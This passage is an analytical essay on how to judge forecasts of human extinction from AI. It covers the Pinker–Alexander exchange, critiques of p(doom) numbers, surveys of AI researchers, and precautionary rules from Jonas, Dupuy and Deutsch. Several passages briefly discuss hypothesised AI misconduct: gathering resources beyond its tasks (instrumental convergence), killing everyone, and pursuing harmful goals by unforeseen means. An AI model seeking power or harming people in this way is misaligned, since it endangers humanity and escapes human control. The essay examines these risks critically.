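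Pinker complains that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just short of the human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to correlate in people, rats and other animals, and in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

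Engineers may have produced the pattern in AI by working on each skill separately, just as they made cars faster, safer and more economical over the decades. Alexander replies that AI models often improved at skills nobody had specifically trained. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, since even a superintelligent chemist would have to wait for results. That might slow such a system down, but an AI could be dangerous without knowing everything if it were better than people at whatever decides a conflict.

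Pinker also denies that intelligence brings a drive for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that the two occur together in humans because evolution produced both, and that engineers can build intelligence without ambition. Most people who fear AI accept this but argue, as Carlsmith did, that money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Arepo (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that writers have defined the idea too vaguely for it to have predicted anything, and that similar armchair predictions have usually failed. Researchers could make the idea more precise by giving AI systems many unrelated goals and measuring whether they gather more resources than their tasks require.

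Another disagreement is over whether AI could kill everyone and keep running. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, reports that Pinker thinks AI's need for human-made chips and electricity protects people, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. If Pinker is right, an AI that killed everyone soon would cut off its own supplies. This is a stronger objection to Coxon's "end of the decade" than to a forecast for 2036, because robots may do much more of the work by then.

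Alexander's best evidence is Pinker's record on AI progress, which he traces to 2019. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander writes, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids.

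These misses are a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions about what AI will be unable to do. They are much weaker evidence about what very capable AI would do to people, which is where the two men differ most. Pinker's winning bet against Rees concerned a different danger, so it doesn't support his view on that question either. Alexander also chose which of Pinker's statements to quote, and a proper score would have to cover all of them.

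Pinker puts Alexander's estimate of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also quotes the lurid ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a comment from that year in which Pinker described people who worry about AI as starting from a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another". According to Robbins, he dismisses their figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker can't easily argue both that Alexander's number is too high and that it means nothing, because the comparison with Rubio makes sense only if the number means something.

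Finally, Pinker thinks that alarm does harm. He argued in an earlier article that people have limited money, brainpower and capacity for anxiety, and that worrying about exotic dangers uses up what they need for climate change and nuclear war. Fear can also create danger directly, as when governments refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first because they want them available against supposed existential threats such as cyberattacks. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, agrees that the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse, though he liked Coxon's thread for revealing what people inside the companies think.

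Neither Pinker nor Marcus measures how much attention AI takes from other dangers, and the warning about the ozone layer shows that alarm can also do a lot of good. A harmful warning can still be true, so any harm that alarm does is a reason to word warnings carefully, but not to lower estimates of the risk.

The exchange is typical of the wider debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises of arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including those behind 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, largely agree about today's technology and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Better information about today's models would therefore settle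 less of the debate than one might hope.

### Whether such a number means anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case against governments acting on these estimates. They think that a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that past frequencies, models and expert judgement all fail to provide one. They largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics estimating this one.

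An insurer can justify a driver's premium by pointing to accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

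A reliable model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, which they can use to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

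That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, an expert at the upper quartile gave an estimate of the risk at least a hundred times that given by a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think a good record can show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the Brier score reliably showed which was better.

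That figure is so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, mostly about ordinary events, and luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. A few hundred might be enough if they all concerned very unlikely events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, when the true probability is one in a million, expects about three to happen and will almost certainly see none. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. It is therefore possible to identify people who exaggerate small risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a few hundred events comparable to extinction by AI, and skill at judging the risk of rare earthquakes might not carry over.

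They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is too low far more than one that is too high. This is less of a problem than it seems. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should say about 5%. Although that is about fifty times her lower figure and half her higher one, it is the correct probability given what she knows.

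Tim Harford's doubts are more about the purpose of the numbers. He asks what a sensible estimate would look like, and notes that people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention. He also tells of a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand might have left them unprepared for laptops. Similarly, two people who agree on a 10% chance of extinction may have learned nothing about which failure to prevent.

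On the subjective view of probability, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability is a degree of belief. Hubinger's statement then means he is more confident of extinction by 2036 than of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent, or betting on them can guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, has spent £1.20 to get back £1. Likewise, nobody can consistently give 10% to extinction by 2036 and 5% to extinction by 2050. But LeCun's beliefs may be as consistent as Hubinger's, so consistency cannot show which of them is right.

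A 10% estimate that reflects deep uncertainty should also change much faster with new evidence than one based on data. If an engine has failed in 100 of 1,000 tests, ten more successes lower the estimated failure rate only to 9.9%. If the 10% was a guess worth about as much as ten tests, the same ten successes halve it to 5%. Both estimates count equally in a decision that people must make today, but if waiting is safe, it is more worthwhile to wait for evidence when the estimate is a guess.

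Governments that refuse to estimate a risk still act as if they had an estimate. Suppose a safety rule costs £1 billion and would prevent a £50 billion disaster. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive, without naming a probability, has acted as if the chance were below 2%.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In a March 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander named the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which a person argues that nobody can predict what AI will do and concludes that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would take that as a reason to relax.

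Alexander was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who called the post a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). Cowen complained that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for situations where nobody knows the odds. He also argued that AI was coming anyway, that China mattered a great deal and that people could not make AI safer until they had seen more of it. These last three points are about what to do, and they might justify going ahead even at a 10% risk, so a person can accept all of them without thinking the risk is small.

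Alexander's argument has a limit too, because not knowing a risk doesn't make it high. The probability one assigns under complete ignorance depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating each possibility as equally likely gives the starship a 50% chance of attacking if the options are to attack or not, but a one in three chance if they are to attack, trade or fly past. So Alexander has removed one bad reason for a very low estimate, but anyone who says 10% or 25% still has to give reasons for that figure.

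Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy, since they recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or small. But they also reject restrictions on AI development and predict that these would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence about AI.

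### What researchers and audiences answer

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that high estimates come from a biased sample of people. They argue that belief in AI's power draws people into AI research, and that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment within the AI safety community. Surveys of AI researchers in general are a partial check on this bias, because most of those researchers do not work on safety.

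Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run such a survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published the 2024 results in 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences took part, and that most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more. About 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

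The phrase covers more than Hubinger's forecast did, because people could lose control of their future and still survive. The phrase also had no ten-year deadline. A researcher who answered 10% may therefore think extinction by 2036 is very unlikely.

Answers to the 2023 survey varied widely. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 researchers answered a question with the same description of the outcome, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The half who said 5% or less added at most 2.5 points to that mean, so the other half averaged at least 27%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The "more than half" of 2024 may therefore reflect little or no increase in worry.

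Critics of these surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. The journal version of the 2023 results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups the organisers could compare, but it doesn't rule out that worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply.

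For their study, Kestin and Soares put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the question both before and after the event.

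| Who answered | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience after the talk | 89 | 60–80% | 56.9% |

The audience's median was about ten times the researchers' before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares give the obvious explanation that people chose to attend an event with an alarming title. They had also told the audience to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes many ways people might avoid disaster.

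The talk itself had a smaller effect on the answers. About 60% of the audience did not change theirs, 29 people raised them and six lowered them. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Newcomers changed their answers most, by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously. The high figures largely reflect who attended and provide hardly any evidence about AI.

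### Commercial motives

Many critics think that AI companies talk about extinction to make money. They argue that the warning advertises the product, because anything powerful enough to kill everyone must also be powerful enough for office work. Companies may also hope for rules that only the largest of them can afford to follow. Anthropic's coming share sale made both suspicions more plausible.

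Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies worry too, including the academics in the survey. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so they probably did not invent it to sell a product.

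This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, though it doesn't rule out companies exploiting a sincere belief. It also weakens the idea that insiders must have seen something alarming. If Amodei already held the belief in 2013, it can't have come from what he has since seen inside his company. Someone who joined a laboratory unworried and became worried there would be better evidence for that idea.

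The other side has interests as well. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups amplified the attacks on people who warn about AI, although he grants that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Rejecting views because the people who hold them have a financial interest would rule out almost everyone in this dispute.

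Selection can distort an average even when everybody is honest. If 100 of 1,000 students are already very worried about AI, and 18% of them go into AI safety but only 2% of the rest do, the field has 18 worried members and 18 others. Half of the field is then worried, compared with a tenth of the students, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Selection can also work the other way, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it or may resign, as Coxon did, leaving calmer colleagues behind.

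Bayes' rule shows how much either problem should matter. Suppose an impartial expert has a 90% chance of raising the alarm if a danger is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her alarm has a likelihood ratio of three. If a salesman's chances are 90% and 80%, his alarm has a ratio of about 1.1. A listener who started with a 10% estimate that the danger is serious should move to 25% after hearing the expert, but only to about 11% after hearing the salesman. A bad motive brings the ratio closer to one, which is a reason to stay near the original 10% but not to go below it.

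Harford tells a story about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. Louis had every reason to ignore the forecast once he saw its purpose, but he could not work out from that purpose when he would die. Other people can check an argument, unlike a bare prediction such as the astrologer's. If Hubinger says that researchers have no tested way to control a system smarter than themselves, a critic can look for one, and the result will not depend on how many Anthropic shares Hubinger owns.

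## Rules proposed for weighing grim forecasts

Governments often have to decide how to respond to a danger before anyone can finish checking the argument for it. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some are rules for acting on a grim forecast, and it is a mistake to use them to estimate how likely the forecast is to be true.

### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

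The best-known rule is to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", as quoted by Dinneen (2014) in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. It comes from Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), which is about what people owe to future generations now that technology lets them ruin the conditions for human life. Many scholars trace the precautionary principle to this book. The principle holds that governments should guard against serious harm even before science has proved the danger.

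In a passage reprinted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, Jonas argues that people should give more weight to bad forecasts when the stakes are so high and knowledge is so poor. The effects of technology reach further than anyone can predict, and he treats this uncertainty as the reason for the rule, rather than as a reason to disregard the future when deciding what to do today.

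Jonas also holds that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. A leader may sometimes risk everything other people have, but only to save them from the greatest evil, not to bring them the greatest good. For example, a nation might fight a desperate war to escape destruction. Jonas thinks the great ventures of technology don't qualify, because people undertake them to improve a life that is already bearable.

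These are reasons to choose cautiously, but they do not make catastrophe more likely. Suppose two equally good scientists disagree about a new pesticide. One expects larger harvests, and the other fears that it will make the soil permanently barren. A government that follows Jonas will refuse the pesticide, though it has no reason to think the second scientist is more likely to be right. Jonas himself says that his imagined disasters serve "not as proofs but as illustrations". A forecaster who applied his rule to probabilities and always reported the highest plausible figure would be badly calibrated.

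One of his further reasons does concern probability. He compared a bold venture to a shot at a target, which has many ways to miss and only one to hit. Misses are tolerable in evolution because it works in small steps, while modern technology takes a few enormous ones. He is right about large steps, since people can't learn from an error that kills them. But a venture with many ways to fail may still be unlikely to fail if the people running it are skilled.

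Jonas also thinks fear can teach people what they value, because "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". People fear a violent death without effort, but hardly anyone feels afraid for strangers who will live in three hundred years. He therefore thinks people have a duty to imagine what might happen to those strangers and to let the thought affect them. Fear used in this way does not show how likely the imagined events are.

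Jonas's rule is hardest to apply when there is a prophecy of doom on both sides. He calls it an unconditional duty, not a calculation of advantage, and rules out every "all or nothing" bet with humanity. But every policy, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ending humanity. A country that gives up powerful rockets because they can carry warheads also gives up a defence against asteroids. If people may not accept any risk of extinction, they may neither keep the rockets nor give them up, so they have to compare probabilities to choose.

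Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary. He considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might be needed, and even a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Some critics call him authoritarian for this. Dinneen replies that Jonas meant these passages to frighten readers into changing willingly, while they still had the choice. If so, the passages are a doubtful way to inform people about a risk, because he wrote them for their effect on readers.

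### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy writes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that people live in the shadow of catastrophes that could end the human race. He thinks the main obstacle to preventing them is disbelief. People have heard the evidence, but they picture many possible futures, some of which avoid the disaster, so they feel no urgency. Caution in the face of scientific uncertainty doesn't overcome this disbelief. According to Delannoy, who reviewed Dupuy's 2002 book for the journal *Futuribles*, Dupuy stresses the limits of the precautionary principle and comes close to calling it self-contradictory.

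He proposes instead that people treat the future as single and fixed, with the catastrophe already in it, then look back from that point and ask what they could have done. The Philosophical Salon describes this as accepting the catastrophe as inevitable and then acting to undo it.

This looks contradictory, because a catastrophe that people prevent was not inevitable. Dupuy finds the same problem in the biblical story of Jonah, who runs away when God tells him to prophesy against Nineveh. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah expects the people to repent and God to spare them, which would make him a false prophet. Dupuy wants a prophecy that helps avert the disaster and, unlike an ordinary self-defeating forecast, remains true.

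A little arithmetic shows when a forecast can survive its own announcement. Suppose that alarm makes people act, so that announcing a probability *f* leads to an actual probability of

0.5 × (1 − *f*)

If a forecaster announces a 0% risk, people relax and the actual risk is 50%. If she announces 100%, they do everything they can and the risk falls to zero. Both forecasts are false. One third is the only forecast that is true after people react to it, since 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. An honest forecaster who can predict the reaction has to say 33%, even though a false 100% would make people safer.

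Dupuy's solution is to leave some chance of disaster in the future. He wants a picture of the catastrophe that is repellent and credible enough to make people prevent it, barring an accident, and the possibility of that accident keeps the threat real. In *Reasoning the Disaster*, Simmons (2016) quotes Dupuy's claim that a catastrophe that never happens still "retains the status of a possibility", because it will always be true that it could have happened.

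The main objection is that Dupuy asks people to believe something because the belief would be useful, which isn't evidence that it is true. If people learn that experts call a disaster inevitable to get them to prevent it, they have good reason to doubt those experts. If the experts hide their purpose, they are deceiving people, who may ignore the next warning when they find out. The belief may not even be useful, since a patient who thinks nothing can save him may stop taking his medicine.

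Dupuy's defenders can reply that people need only adopt his view as an exercise. The psychologist Gary Klein developed a similar exercise for businesses, called a premortem. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed badly and each write down why, without having to believe that it will fail. A forecaster can also be alarming without saying anything false by giving a separate forecast for a world where nobody acts.

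### Deutsch on knowledge nobody has yet

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that caution of this kind is itself dangerous. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism". He also distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse in 2200, but how people will live then depends on discoveries they have not made, and anyone who could describe such a discovery today would already have made it. Deutsch takes this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper.

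Deutsch adds what he calls the principle of optimism, that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge. If the laws of physics don't forbid a cure for a disease, people die of it only because nobody has learned how to cure it.

Deutsch concludes that prophecy tends towards pessimism, because a forecaster can see a danger and project it forward but can't include a remedy that nobody has thought of. He recalls hearing in the 1970s that colour television had no future, because the screens needed the rare element europium and the known supply would run out. Engineers later built screens that worked differently. Ehrlich's forecast of famine failed in much the same way.

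Ignoring remedies that don't exist yet could bias a forecast by a large amount. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with today's remedies, but there is a 60% chance that somebody will find a new remedy that cuts the risk to 1%. The correct forecast is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.6%. A forecaster who considers only today's remedies will say 10%, which is more than double the correct figure.

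But a forecaster who leaves out future knowledge also leaves out the dangers it will create. Nobody in 1900 could have put nuclear weapons on a list of threats. Chemists developed CFCs in the late 1920s as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. A forecaster a few years earlier would have missed both this replacement and its threat to the ozone layer. Deutsch accepts that solutions bring new problems, and expects people to solve those as well. Whether forecasts lean towards pessimism therefore depends on whether they omit more remedies or more dangers, which may vary by subject.

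A remedy may also come too late. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, but effective combinations of drugs reached patients only in 1996, after millions of people had died. The principle of optimism implies that a remedy was possible all along, but not that it would arrive in time. Suppose that each year a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and a remedy has a 4% chance of being found. The catastrophe then has about a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of coming first, even though people would eventually find the remedy if they survived long enough.

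Popper's argument also rules out less than Deutsch needs. It shows that nobody can know what a future discovery will be, but people can still estimate how fast discoveries will come. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and it did for decades, through inventions he could not have described. If such estimates were impossible, nobody could say that a remedy would probably arrive in time either. Deutsch rejects blind optimism as well as blind pessimism, so he can't use his argument to show that a particular risk is low.

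### When a precaution is worth its cost

Jonas and Deutsch disagree about caution in general, but a government usually has to decide on one precaution at a time. The standard method in economics is to compare what a precaution costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent. It is worth having if

probability of the disaster > cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a precaution costs 1, the disaster would cost 1,000, and the precaution halves the risk. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above a threshold of 1/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects the precaution to save 5, and someone who puts it at 20% expects it to save 100. Both should take the precaution, so their disagreement about the risk doesn't affect this decision.

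Their disagreement matters more when the precaution is expensive. The table keeps the loss at 1,000 and the share of risk removed at half.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Person who says 1% | Person who says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 | 2% | Refuses | Accepts |
| 50 | 10% | Refuses | Accepts |
| 150 | 30% | Refuses | Refuses |

Settling which of two forecasts is right is worthwhile only if the threshold for acting lies between them. For AI, it might lie between them for a ban on building more capable systems, but not for a cheap test for dangerous abilities.

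The share of risk that a precaution removes is also a forecast, and people can disagree about it just as strongly. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but expects a safety test to remove only a thousandth of it expects the test to save 0.2, and should refuse to pay 1 for it. The most pessimistic person may therefore reject a modest precaution that a more hopeful person supports. Precautions also overlap. After the first halves the risk, a second that halves the remainder prevents only half as much harm, so its threshold is 0.4%.

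A well-known objection concerns tiny probabilities of enormous losses, because the formula's threshold approaches zero as the loss grows. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy a trillion inhabited planets unless his victim gives him £10. If she thinks there is a one in a billion chance that he can do it, the expected loss is still a thousand planets, so under the formula she should pay. If she hesitates, he can threaten more planets. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice.

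The victim can reply that bigger threats are less believable, and that refusing might save just as many planets for some reason she hasn't thought of. Philosophers have also suggested ignoring any probability below a certain floor. That works for a single threat, but people who ignore each of a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks run a total risk of about 0.1%.

This objection applies when an argument rests entirely on the size of the loss and nobody has given a reason for the probability. It also applies to Jonas's absolute ban, which in effect treats the loss as infinite, so that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would forbid an action. It is not a good reply to someone who gives reasons for a 1% or 10% risk of extinction, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

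Precautions can also cause harm. After the attacks of September 11th, many Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. If a precaution has a chance *q* of causing the same loss it is meant to prevent, it is worth having only if

probability × share of the risk removed − *q* > cost / loss

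With the earlier figures, a person who puts the risk at 1% should accept the precaution only if *q* is below 0.4%, while a person who puts it at 20% should accept it as long as *q* is below 9.9%. They may therefore disagree about a cheap precaution that is dangerous, even though they agreed about a harmless one. For example, a treaty against advanced AI might prevent an AI catastrophe but lead to a war between countries that accuse each other of breaking it.

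### Separating scenario writers from estimators

The formula requires a probability estimate, but people who have just imagined a catastrophe in detail are poorly placed to provide one, because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group imagine the catastrophes and another estimate their probabilities.

In one proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe and sends it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their answers with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result, and writes the next account.

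The American government already does part of this. The Treasury has asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium exploded in the centre of Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. They had to estimate the claims for damaged property, lost business and workers' medical treatment. The Treasury asked mainly about losses, though, so the exercise doesn't show that insurers can estimate how often such a bomb would go off.

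Carpenter and colleagues want to correct what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst disaster so far is the worst that can happen. In their model, the expected yearly loss from a type of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. A disaster that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. If it has not happened yet, an analyst who relies on past events and counts only a quarter of the risk from such disasters will include just $50 million of that.

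This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are too anxious. If both the writers and the underwriters exaggerate, the procedure can lead a government to ban something safe, and an analyst who ignored the imagined disaster would have done better. In the model, separating writers from underwriters helps if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. They may not, and sceptical underwriters could also dismiss a real danger.

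Something like this separation has already happened with Carlsmith's argument. Superforecasters judged the premises he had written and reached a far lower overall probability than he did. Separating the roles can evidently change an estimate a lot, but nobody knows whether it made this one more accurate.

Underwriters would need to estimate the chance of any similar attack on any city, which is what a government needs to know, because the chance of that exact bomb on that street corner at that hour is practically zero. Even a complete set of such estimates covers only the disasters that somebody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues leave the rest out of their total. They suggest using varied teams of writers, since one team may keep producing the same few dramatic stories. They also warn that an AI with harmful goals might choose actions that people had not thought of. Keeping some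 scenarios secret could help against this, but it would stop outsiders from checking them.

Insurers normally have a strong reason to estimate risks well, because they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. When they can't estimate a risk, they may refuse to cover it, as many did with terrorism after September 2001, until Congress agreed that the government would share the losses. Insurers don't have the same financial reason to estimate the risk of extinction well, because they would never have to pay a claim for it.

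Researchers could still test the separation of scenario writing from probability estimation on smaller events. They could have people write scenarios for cyberattacks, power cuts and factory accidents in the coming year, then ask both the writers and a group of outsiders to estimate the probabilities. After a few hundred scenarios, Brier scores would show whether the outsiders' estimates were more accurate.
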